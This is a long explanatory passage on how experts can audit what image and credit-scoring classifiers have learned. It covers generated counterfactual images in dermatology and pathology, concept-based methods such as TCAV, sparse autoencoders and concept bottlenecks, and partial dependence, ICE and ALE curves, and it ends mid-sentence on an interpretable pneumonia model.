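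The attributes also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma wrongly classified one harmless lesion as melanoma partly because of its irregular pigment network and dark colour. The dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a biopsy for the same reasons. Another false alarm, which has the same effect on accuracy, was partly due to the lack of prominent grooves in the surrounding skin, a much less reasonable basis for suspecting melanoma.

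Agreement with dermatologists did not guarantee good performance either. Scanoma agreed with them most closely about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers made more accurate predictions.

### When a generator changes too much or too little

In clinical images, darker skin around the lesion was the second most common difference, and it consistently pointed towards malignancy. It was most prominent for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The classifier may have been more likely to suspect cancer in people with darker skin, or it may have responded to shadows or exposure. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which, because the generator may have changed skin tone and lighting together.

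The main objection to generated counterfactuals is that, as in feature visualisation, a generator may add whatever usually goes with an attribute in its training photos. If most lit headlamps in an insurer's photos appear at dusk, a generator that switches on a lamp may also darken the road. The assessor would notice the lamp and might conclude that it changed the model's output, when the darker road did.

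A generator can also fail to draw something that the classifier uses. The older version of DeGrave and colleagues' method reproduced fine details such as hair poorly. After they changed the generator's design, hair turned out to affect some of the classifiers. The dermatologists might have missed this if the generator had kept smearing the hair. The audit also reveals little about features that are rare in the photos, such as sticking plasters.

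To test the pink tint without a generator, the team shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a standard formula and ran the results through the classifiers. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, consistent with the generated pairs. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. Because the formula changes only colour, this is strong evidence that colour by itself affects the classifiers.

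The researchers also retrained the generators from scratch, and the same attributes differed between the benign and malignant versions of the images. The results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but they could still reflect a bias that every such generator would learn from the same photos.

The team could not check most attributes as it had checked colour, because no reliable tool existed for adding or removing an irregular pigment network without changing the rest of the image. The evidence is therefore stronger for the pink tint than for the other attributes. Some suspicions are easier to test outside medicine. For example, an insurer can photograph the same undamaged car with its lamps off and then on, without editing any images.

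### Diffusion models make more realistic images

Since these two studies, many researchers have replaced GANs with diffusion models, which are easier to train and usually produce more realistic images. Ilanchezian and colleagues add noise to a retinal photo but stop halfway through the usual process, so that much of the original structure remains. As the diffusion model removes the noise, gradients from the classifiers steer the image towards "diseased" or "healthy", while a penalty keeps it close to the original. With a weak penalty, the lesions are clearer but the blood vessels start to change too.

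In a test of realism, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw two real photos and one generated image at a time and tried to pick out the generated one. They succeeded in 36.3% of trials, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists spotted images from an older method, which didn't use a diffusion model, about 90% of the time. For cross-sectional scans of the retina, experts still identified the generated images more often than chance.

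In another test, five ophthalmologists looked for diabetic retinopathy in 20 real and 20 generated images. They were right for 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones. But the researchers had chosen generated images that most participants in the first test had taken for real, so the result applies to the method's more convincing images. The sample is also too small to rule out a sizeable difference in accuracy.

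A convincing image may not show what the classifier uses, because the diffusion model may add several kinds of lesion even when the classifier responds to only one. In this study, part of the guidance came from the second classifier, which was less accurate than the one being explained. Ilanchezian and colleagues mainly propose the images for educating patients and training doctors, where realism matters more than how closely the images follow one classifier.

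In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated the realism of 70 generated and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which, and often gave both kinds middling scores. The researchers did not compare the classifier's predictions on matched pairs of images because they thought this would reveal little about what it had learned. The expert review therefore evaluates only the image generator.

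### Altering tissue on a microscope slide

Several recent methods deal with pathology, where a classifier examines stained tissue. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes MoPaDi, which represents a small square of tissue, called a tile, as 512 numbers. MoPaDi shifts these numbers in the direction that raises the classifier's score for another class, and a diffusion model redraws the tile from the new numbers.

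The MoPaDi study addressed one form of the objection by separating the effect of staining from that of tissue structure. For a classifier that predicts a genetic marker of bowel cancer, the changes in prediction came mostly from structure. This is reassuring, because laboratories stain their slides differently. However, the classifiers in the study used features from MoPaDi's own encoder, so a hospital could not assume that MoPaDi's altered images would explain a classifier bought from someone else.

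*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) extended such editing from single tiles to whole slides, which can contain billions of pixels. The program selects the tiles that most influence the classifier and edits them to look more like a tissue pattern associated with another diagnosis. It edits overlapping areas in turn so that the new tissue joins up, then runs the altered slide through the same classifier.

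The number of tiles the program has to change shows how little tissue can alter the model's prediction. For bowel tissue, the average probability of cancer approached 1 after the program had edited about 6% of the tiles. For a change from one grade of prostate cancer to a higher one, editing about 1% raised the probability above 0.9. A pathologist can judge whether so little tissue should decide the grade.

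Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two assessing each case. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than those of two simpler methods. In 58 of 60, they said the edited image fitted the intended diagnosis better than the original did. These results reflect well on the generated images, but the questions were fairly easy. The original showed a different condition, so even a partial change towards the intended diagnosis could make the edited image fit better. The pathologists were also not asked whether anything else had changed.

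SCALE also shows a trade-off between making altered images realistic and isolating a single cause. When Qin and colleagues altered one internal feature at a time, the images often had visible faults or unintended changes. Steering towards a complete example of a tissue pattern worked better and produced believable tissue, but a complete pattern includes many properties, and the classifier may be responding to only one of them.

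### Asking for one change and measuring it

The methods so far start with a desired answer from the classifier and search for image changes that produce it. *CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) instead lets the user choose the change, such as larger cell nuclei or a brighter stain. A diffusion model then draws the tissue with and without that change, using the same random noise and keeping all other settings fixed. The classifier plays no part in making the images, so the diffusion model cannot add other changes just because they raise the classifier's score.

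Before testing a classifier, Singhal and Rai check that the generated images show the requested change. Three programs find the nuclei in these images and measure their size, shape and colour. One had also been used to train the generator and choose its best images, while the other two were independent. When Singhal and Rai raised a setting in steps, the measured property nearly always rose in the same order. The main exception was the smoothness of the nuclei's outlines, for which one independent program's measurements agreed only moderately with the setting.

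They then tested three classifiers that predict the subtype of a breast cancer. Changing the brightness of the stain altered the predicted subtype in 35% to 39% of cases (35% for the most accurate classifier), about as often as enlarging the nuclei did. Rotating the image altered it in 15% to 29% of cases. Neither the stain nor the orientation of a slide should determine the subtype, so a pathologist would have good reason to object.

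Measuring the images confirms that the nuclei grew, which answers part of the objection. However, it cannot rule out changes in properties that nobody measured, as Singhal and Rai acknowledge. They also leave validation by experts to future work. Pathologists could help by listing the properties that usually change with nuclear size, so that the programs can measure those too.

The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that edits can break biological rules, such as those governing the shape of nuclei, and that interpreting the edits requires expert review. If a change never occurs in real tissue, the classifier's response to it may tell us little about how it classifies tissue from patients.

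### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. Their method avoids this by taking pixel values from real images. Given a brain scan that a classifier labels as healthy, the program finds the most similar scan labelled as having a tumour. It has already identified a small part of that scan that is enough to produce the "tumour" label, by masking different parts and checking how the classifier labels the result.

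The program then places a small rectangle on the healthy scan and gradually shifts the pixel values inside it towards the borrowed values. If the model's answer doesn't change, the program tries a larger rectangle. A doctor can choose where to put the rectangle to test whether changing a particular structure is enough to change the answer. Running the program again gives the same result, whereas generators often depend on random noise.

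Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions. They report that its altered images changed the classifiers' answers while staying closer to the originals than images from methods that use generators. The altered area may not look like a real tumour, but they argue that this is acceptable in an audit. A classifier has a fault if a small patch that no doctor would call a tumour changes its answer.

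However, giving up realism brings back part of the problem with adversarial examples. The classifier may react to an odd patch because it has never seen anything like it, which would reveal little about what it normally treats as a tumour. A doctor could look for the same feature in real scans before concluding that the classifier relies on it. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether doctors find the images useful.

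## Can a model's concepts be listed and named?

In the eye study by Lang and colleagues, the panel could see some attributes change but could not name them. With a list of named concepts, an assessor can say at once whether a "dent" score should depend on reflections. However, a name may not fit what the network responds to, so an expert should ask who or what chose it and whether anyone compared it with the network's behaviour.

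### Concepts that the expert supplies

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user choose the concept. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), defines a concept by examples. An assessor interested in reflections collects photos of cars with reflections. A program runs these and some random photos through the trained classifier and records the activations at one layer. It then fits a linear separator, a flat boundary between the activations for the reflection photos and those for the random ones. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the reflection photos.

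The program next asks whether moving a photo's activations slightly in that direction would raise the class score. For a photo with activations a, the sensitivity is

S = ∇h_c(a) · v,

where ∇h_c(a) is the gradient of the logit for class c with respect to the activations, and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of photos of the class for which S is positive.

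In an invented example, the layer has only two units. Two photos with reflections have activations of (4, 5) and (5, 6), and two without have (1, 1) and (0, 1). The shortest line between the groups runs from (1, 1) to (4, 5), a step of 3 in one unit and 4 in the other. The step is 5 long, so dividing it by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The table applies this vector to five photos labelled "dent".

| Photo | Gradient of the "dent" logit | Sensitivity to "reflection" |
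|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| C | (−1, 1.5) | 0.6 |
| D | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 |
| E | (1, −1) | −0.2 |

For photo A, the calculation is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so a step of 0.1 towards "reflection" would raise the logit by about 0.2. Four of the five sensitivities are positive, which gives a TCAV score of 0.8. The score does not depend on the size of each effect, so photo D counts as much as photo A, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that reflections account for 80% of the decision.

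Even a random set of photos produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photos for comparison, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of an ImageNet network, "dotted" failed this test for zebras, although it had at first seemed important.

They also tested TCAV on a task where they could work out the right answer. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Testing the networks on photos without captions showed how much each had relied on the words. All four recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV scores also showed this. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption more than others, and the TCAV scores reflected these differences.

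In a medical example, a network graded diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade. This was consistent with a known fault, that the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

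### When a direction means more than its name

In TCAV, the expert writes the label, and the repeated runs check only that the direction gives stable scores. A stable direction could still represent something that merely accompanies the concept. *Probing the Probes* examined this for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, using ResNet50's activations. For each object, the researchers fitted a separator to 50 photos with the object and 50 without. They then gathered photos that this separator had wrongly accepted and used them as the positive examples for a second separator.

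The second separator was trained without any correct examples of the object, but it was still right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary separator and 50% for guessing. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the similarity between "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44.

Part of this overlap may be harmless, since a cow mistaken for a horse does share legs and a coat with one. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test photos, and the ordinary separators' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which could explain some of the fall. But generated pictures of the "car" direction also contained road and vegetation, and the "building" direction often depended on the top corners of the photo, where the sky would be.

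Separators trained on outlines of the object lost less accuracy when the background changed than those trained on a yes-or-no label for the whole photo. Their accuracy fell from 63% to 59%, but they were less accurate on ordinary photos. The standard vectors still carried some meaning. Moving along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most unrelated classes.

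An assessor's photos of reflections would probably show mostly dark, polished cars parked outdoors, and the resulting vector might represent all of those features as well as reflections. Photos of the same cars under cover would make better counterexamples than random photos. Sorting new photos by how closely they match the vector also helps show what it represents. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, which suggests that the vector partly represented business clothes.

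### Letting a program find the concepts

TCAV can test for a concept such as lit headlamps only if someone thinks of it first. Other methods break the activations down into recurring patterns, which are named afterwards.

One of them, CRAFT, uses non-negative matrix factorisation. A program collects a table A in which each row holds the activations for one image patch. It looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and make

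‖A − UW‖²

as small as possible. Each row of W is a pattern of activations, and U records how much of each pattern every patch contains. Suppose three patches have activations of (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (4, 3, 3). Two patterns, (4, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), are enough to rebuild all of them, because the last patch is the sum of the other two. If one patch shows a lamp and another a scratch, the last may well show both.

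The result is a set of unnamed patterns, each illustrated by the patches that contain the most of it. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds names in a separate step. ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, which does not see the network's activations, writes phrases suited to the data set, such as "oval petals" for flowers, and CLIP scores how well each phrase matches the pictures that CRAFT has extracted. Xiong and colleagues then remove concepts that contribute to mistakes and retrain the network to match, which raised accuracy by up to 2.64%. The gain suggests that the removed concepts were doing harm, but it does not show that their names were correct.

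Sparse autoencoders are now the more common tool. They address the problem that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because networks learn more concepts than they have units. The autoencoder is a small second network. It converts a photo's activations a into another list h, often a longer one, and then tries to rebuild a from h. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|,

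where â is the rebuilt version and λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity in h. Because of the penalty, only a few entries are active for any photo. Each entry is a candidate concept with its own direction in the original activations, much like a concept activation vector that nobody asked for.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, trained such an autoencoder on a 2,048-activation layer of an ImageNet classifier. The autoencoder had 8,192 entries, about 39 of which were active for an average photo. The classifier kept about 97% of its accuracy when it used the activations rebuilt from these entries, so they captured most of the information the classifier uses.

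GPT-4.1 then named each entry from ten images that activated it strongly, with the important regions highlighted, and ten that did not activate it. Half of the non-activating images were otherwise similar to the activating ones, to help GPT-4.1 pick out the difference. De Santis and colleagues call the resulting name "only a hypothesis". In a skin-lesion classifier, GPT-4.1 gave names about skin tone to some entries that counted towards classifying a lesion as an ordinary mole. The researchers suspect that the highlighting had slightly changed how the surrounding skin looked and that GPT-4.1 gave too much weight to the change. A dermatologist who saw only the list might have suspected the classifier of racial bias because of a flaw in the image preparation.

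### Searching a network with words

A list with thousands of entries is too long to read through to check one concern. SemanticLens lets people search a network's components by typing a phrase. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute that developed SemanticLens, says the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025.

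For each unit, a program finds the photos that activate it most, usually about 30, and crops away the parts that contributed little. The cropping uses Concept Relevance Propagation, the method that selected reference images for the age-estimation network. CLIP, or a similar model, converts each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists becomes the unit's position in CLIP's space. CLIP also converts text into positions in the same space, where "palm tree" lies close to pictures of palm trees. The program looks for the unit with the highest value of

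cos(phrase, unit) − cos(empty phrase, unit),

where cos is the cosine similarity of two positions. Subtracting the match with an empty phrase reduces the influence of whatever all texts have in common.

Labelling works the same way. The researchers write a list of phrases, and each unit gets the one that fits best, or none if nothing fits better than the empty phrase. The label therefore depends not only on the network but also on the available photos, the phrases on the list and how well CLIP handles the subject.

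Unlabelled units can be the most interesting. Dreyer and colleagues inspected the unlabelled units that an ImageNet classifier used to recognise an ox, and found some for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. They also tested what such features did, which is much better evidence than the labels. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, without an ox. Pictures with only one of these features seldom scored like a real ox. When a picture combined all three, "ox" was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes more than half the time.

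### Comparing a melanoma model with the ABCDE rule

Dermatologists teach the ABCDE rule to help people spot melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues used it to examine a network that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. They turned each part of the rule into a phrase and searched for it with a version of CLIP trained on skin images.

| Part of the rule | Phrase in the search |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Asymmetric lesion |
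| Border | Ragged border |
| Colour | Blue-white veil |
| Diameter | Large lesion |
| Evolving | Crusty surface |

The last phrase is only a stand-in, since a single photo cannot show how a lesion changes over time. The researchers also added phrases for harmless lesions and for things that should not matter, such as hairs, plasters, rulers and red skin.

Some units matched features a dermatologist would hope to find, including a blue-white veil and irregular streaks for melanoma and a regular border for harmless lesions. Others matched rulers, blue plasters and red skin. Relevance scores showed that the network relied strongly on red skin and plasters as evidence against melanoma, while rulers counted slightly more towards it.

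The team tried two repairs. They switched off 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer, which they had linked to these irrelevant features. Separately, they removed photos with such features, pasted artificial versions of the features onto other photos at random, and retrained the network. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean photos, with accuracy for melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

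They then added rulers, plasters and a reddish tint to clean test photos. The network with the missing units was still almost as sensitive to these changes as before. A red tint lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%, and only retraining reduced the sensitivity substantially. The search had evidently not found all the ways redness affected the answer. Red skin had counted as evidence against melanoma, so a dermatologist who relied on the list of labelled units might have expected the tint to improve accuracy on these lesions.

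### Models that decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from named concepts. It first scores a photo for each concept on a list, such as "yellow legs" or "blue wings", and then computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of these concept scores. An ornithologist can read the weights to see which concepts count towards a barn swallow, and can correct a concept score for a single photo to see how the answer changes. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, a model mistook a skin lesion for basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept's score to zero produced the right diagnosis.

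In the original 2020 version, people labelled the concepts in the training photos. Later versions get a list of concepts from a language model, which saves labour but can produce concepts that no photo could show. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" on one such list for skin lesions.

Concept scores can also carry information unrelated to their names, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a car model should output 0.9 for "hollow" whenever it detects a hollow. It could learn to output 0.91 if a headlamp is lit and 0.89 if not, and the final layer could use the difference. The more concepts there are, the more unrelated information their scores can carry. If a network has 512 activations and the bottleneck has several hundred concepts, the final layer can roughly reconstruct the activations from the concept scores, so the names no longer limit what information it uses.

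De Santis and colleagues showed this by replacing the names with nonsense such as "bird pizza". With either real or nonsense names, an existing method called VLG-CBM nearly matched the accuracy of an ordinary network on 200 bird species while using only one or two concepts per decision. The method first assigns each concept to certain species, then labels it only in photos of those species. "Bird pizza" could therefore become little more than another name for the barn swallow. When the researchers labelled every concept across all species, accuracy fell with both sets of names.

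### Building the list from the original model

The 2026 MIT study by De Santis and colleagues starts from concepts that the original network has learned. They found these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, named them with GPT-4.1, and then had GPT-4.1 mark each one as present or absent in about 1,000 images. They trained a new layer to reproduce these marks and a final layer to choose the class from them. They call the result M-CBM.

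To limit leakage, they restricted how many concepts contribute to a decision. They counted the fewest concepts that together supply 95% of the total contribution to a class score, then averaged this count over images and classes. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the largest two supply 90% and the largest three supply 96%, so the count is three. The table gives accuracy when the average count was five.

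| Task | Original network | M-CBM | Best earlier bottleneck tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.67% | 73.70% | 69.12% |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 79.37% | 72.75% | 64.55% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 76.15% | 72.18% | 62.20% |

M-CBM did better than the earlier bottlenecks but scored 3 to 7 percentage points below the original networks. "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours", De Santis told MIT News in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*. At this limit, real concepts were more accurate than nonsense words on the bird photos, but the two were about equally accurate with ten or more contributing concepts. A long explanation from such a model therefore deserves less trust than a short one, even if every name in it sounds sensible.

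The study tested the names in a limited way. M-CBM's concept scores agreed well with GPT-4.1's labels for new images, with an AUC of 0.90 for birds and 0.81 for skin lesions. But GPT-4.1 had also written the names, so the agreement mainly shows that the labelling was consistent. For birds, GPT-4.1's labels matched human labels 69% of the time when it labelled 25 photos at once and 74% when it labelled them one at a time. The human labels were themselves unreliable, because each came from one non-expert. Showing GPT-4.1 the ImageNet photos one at a time would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250.

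M-CBM is also a new model, so its explanations apply to its own decisions. If an assessor found that an M-CBM version of a damage classifier relied on lit lamps, someone would still have to check whether the original classifier did too.

Some methods filter the list of concepts before anyone sees it. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a language model scores the discovered concepts and discards those with low scores, including descriptions of the background. This makes sense for building a better classifier, but it would be a mistake when auditing the existing one, because the discarded concepts are the shortcuts that an expert wants to find.

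*AnyBottle* (2026) keeps the list short in another way. It adds one concept at a time, choosing whichever best explains the cases where the bottleneck's predictions still differ from those of a black-box model. It also uses fewer concepts for easy inputs than for hard ones.

Two of the eight data sets in *AnyBottle* consist of text, and the same tools apply to language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations that a passage produces into entries, and another language model reads the passages that activate an entry most and proposes a label for it. De Santis and colleagues trace this kind of automatic naming to 2023 research on language-model neurons. Suppose an entry in a model that reads claims letters has the label "water damage". A claims handler could take new letters, including some that mention water but no damage, and use the label to predict which ones will activate the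 entry. If the predictions fail, the label is wrong or too broad, even if it fits the passages it was based on.

### A vision model with 8,192 named concepts

In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics build named concepts into a general-purpose vision model. They presented the work at a conference in September 2026, according to idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026). CFM applies a sparse autoencoder to the activations that CLIP produces for each small patch of an image, so a user can see where each concept occurs. It has 8,192 concepts, about 12 of which are active in a typical patch.

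Training makes the first group of concepts rebuild the activations alone, then makes a larger group that includes them do the same, and so on, so the early concepts become broad and the later ones add detail. A program then looks for concepts that are nearly always active in the same patches as a broader one and records them as its children, such as "sailboat" under "ship boat".

To name each concept, the program picks the vocabulary word whose position in CLIP's space is closest to the concept's direction. For a child concept, it first adds the parents' directions to the child's, because the child's own direction may contain only the detail that sets it apart.

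Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to judge about 1,000 concepts, with five people for each. Participants rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent, based on the image regions that activated each one most. When people wrote their own names for the concepts, these were closer in meaning to CFM's names than to names drawn at random. This is a weak test, because "vehicle" would be closer than a random name even for a concept that responds only to wheels. The researchers acknowledge that naming still needs improvement.

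A classifier built on CFM's concepts reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one built directly on CLIP. On photos of places, the CFM classifier reached 55.4% and the CLIP one 55.1%. When outlining objects in images, CFM scored 41.3 for overlap with outlines drawn by people, and its closest opaque counterpart scored 41.4.

These results show that the conversion into concepts loses little information, but because of leakage they are weak evidence that the names explain the decisions. CFM has many times more concepts than CLIP has activations per patch. DN-CBM, an earlier bottleneck on the same type of CLIP model, illustrates the risk. Its ImageNet accuracy is 79.5% in the comparison by Wittenmayer and colleagues, but only 60.2% in the one by De Santis and colleagues, where an average of five concepts had to supply nearly all of each decision. The set-ups may differ in other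 ways, but the 19-point gap suggests that much of the accuracy depends on many small contributions that no expert would read.

Changing a concept and watching the output tests its name more directly. Wittenmayer and colleagues connected CFM to a language model that writes captions and suppressed single concepts. Suppressing "cake" removed the cake from one photo's caption but left the drink, and suppressing "drink" did the reverse. Few examples are published, but an expert could ask for the same demonstration with any concept on the list.

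## How can an expert check what a credit model has learned?

Each column of a loan application already has a name that a credit officer understands, so nobody has to find and name the concepts that go into a credit model. But the officer still can't see how the model uses them. The model may predict higher risk from debt only above some amount, its prediction may depend on how debt compares with income, or it may use another column that merely tends to rise and fall with debt.

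To judge this, the officer needs something to compare the model with. Lenders usually have a credit framework, a written set of criteria on income, existing debt, repayment history and security (the house, car or other asset the lender can claim if the borrower stops paying). One framework might limit debt to half of yearly income and exclude anyone who has defaulted in the past three years. The model learns instead from records of past loans and whether the borrowers repaid. Where the two disagree, the model may have picked up a quirk of those records or the framework may be out of date, and the officer needs knowledge of lending to decide which.

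### Averaging over applicants

A partial dependence curve shows the model's average output as one input varies and the others keep their observed values. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced these curves in 2001. To draw one for income, a program takes a set of real applicants, gives them all the same income, leaves their other details alone and averages the model's predictions. It then repeats this for other incomes. In symbols,

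PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, cᵢ),

where f is the predicted risk, x is the income that everyone receives, and cᵢ stands for the other details of applicant i out of n.

Suppose a model uses only income and debt. It predicts a default risk of 0.30 if debt exceeds half of income, and 0.05 otherwise. Applicant A has an income of 20,000 and a debt of 5,000, B has 40,000 and 30,000, and C has 100,000 and 20,000. The table gives the model's prediction for each applicant at each of the three incomes.

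| Applicant | Debt | Risk at income 20 | Risk at income 40 | Risk at income 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.217 | 0.133 | 0.05 |

The bottom row is the partial dependence curve. An officer who saw only this curve would conclude that the model predicts lower risk the more a person earns. That is true on average, but the curve hides the model's rule, which depends on debt and income together. The values 0.217 and 0.133 are averages that the model never assigns to any individual.

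The curve also uses applicants who do not exist. To calculate the value at an income of 20, the program combines that income with B's debt of 30, although nobody in the data has both. The only real applicant who earns 20 has a predicted risk of 0.05, less than a quarter of what the curve shows. The real predictions for A, B and C are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05, so they don't fall steadily with income.

Invented combinations of inputs matter more when a model behaves oddly outside its training data, where training does not penalise odd predictions. The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* constructs an example. Its model predicts the sum of two closely related inputs, except in one corner with no data, where it always predicts 2. That empty corner alone causes steep jumps in the partial dependence curves.

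Even a reliable curve describes only the model. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that changing an input shows what causes the model's prediction to change, which may differ from what causes the real outcome. A curve in which predicted default risk falls as income rises does not show that a pay rise would make a particular borrower more likely to repay.

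### Drawing a curve for each applicant

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed plotting the separate curves instead of only their average. They called these individual conditional expectation curves. In the example, these curves are the rows for A, B and C.

On a finer grid of incomes, each applicant's risk drops from 0.30 to 0.05 at a different income, which is 10 for A, 40 for C and 60 for B. Each of these incomes is exactly twice the applicant's debt. An officer who sees these incomes beside the debts can work out the rule and compare it with the limit in the framework.

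Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1,000 simulated cases. One input raised the outcome by 5 per unit in about half of the cases and lowered it by 5 per unit in the rest, depending on the sign of another input. A model trained on these cases had a nearly flat partial dependence curve for the first input, as if that input hardly mattered. The curves for individual cases split into two groups, one rising and one falling.

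They also suggest colouring the curves by a second input. In Boston housing data, the average curve for the age of homes was almost flat. Colouring the curves by number of rooms showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones. A credit officer could colour income curves by debt in the same way. It also helps to mark each applicant's real income with a dot on their curve, because the parts far from the dot are more likely to describe people who don't exist.

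With 10,000 applicants, the plot has too many overlapping lines to read. An analyst can divide the applicants into groups, such as those with high and low debt, and draw an average curve for each. Another option is to vary two inputs together and colour a map by the average prediction. For the invented model, a map of income against debt would show the rule as a straight boundary. But someone has to choose the pair, and a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs. The framework can guide the choice, since a limit on debt relative to income is a reason to map those two inputs together.

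### Keeping to realistic applicants

Averaging the predictions for people who really have about the income in question avoids impossible applicants, but it mixes up the effects of related inputs. In an example from *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, a model values houses only by their number of rooms. Larger houses have more rooms, so averaging the predictions for houses of each size would make floor area appear to raise the price.

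Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects to solve both problems. The program divides income into narrow intervals. For each applicant in an interval, it calculates the prediction at the upper end and subtracts the prediction at the lower end, keeping everything else fixed. It averages these differences within each interval, then adds up the averages from the lowest income to the highest:

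ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant.

Here zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the ends of interval k. The inner sum covers the nₖ applicants whose income lies in that interval, and the outer sum covers the intervals up to x. The constant shifts the curve so that its average over the applicants is zero.

Someone who earns 41,000 might therefore get predictions at 40,000 and 42,000, but never at 20,000. Taking differences also removes the effect of debt itself, because the applicant's debt is the same in both predictions. The method also needs fewer predictions, which saves money if a bank pays a supplier for every score. For 10,000 applicants and 50 incomes, accumulated local effects take 20,000 predictions, two for each applicant, whereas a partial dependence curve takes 500,000.

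The result is still an average, so it too can hide the debt-to-income rule. With only three applicants, it also depends heavily on where the intervals are cut. If the cuts are at 20, 40 and 100, the curve is flat, because nobody's risk changes between the ends of their own interval. If the middle cut moves to 30, the curve falls by 0.25 in the upper interval, because the debts of B and C both exceed half of 30 but not half of 100. Thousands of applicants and narrow intervals would make the curve much more stable, but an officer would still need the individual curves to see that the threshold differs from person to person.

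Sometimes the unusual combinations are worth examining. If the lender plans to start lending to people with low incomes and large debts, the officer needs to know what the model predicts for them. It is better to check these predictions separately, using invented or real applicants, than to include them in an average.

### Models made of curves

The views so far summarise a model that may be far more complicated. A generalised additive model avoids the gap because its curves are the model. It has the form

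log-odds of default = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ),

where β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve for one input. The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, a risk of about 10%. An applicant's debt adds 0.8, a missed payment adds 0.5 and a good income subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.2, a risk of about 23%. The officer can read every one of these numbers from a curve, and nothing else affects the prediction.

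Separate curves for income and debt cannot reproduce the rule in the invented example, because the effect of debt depends on income. The lender would have to supply the debt-to-income ratio as a separate input or add a joint term for income and debt. An officer can inspect the joint term as a coloured map.

The best-known case of people catching an error in such a model comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. It also reports that a less accurate system, which produced readable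 rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

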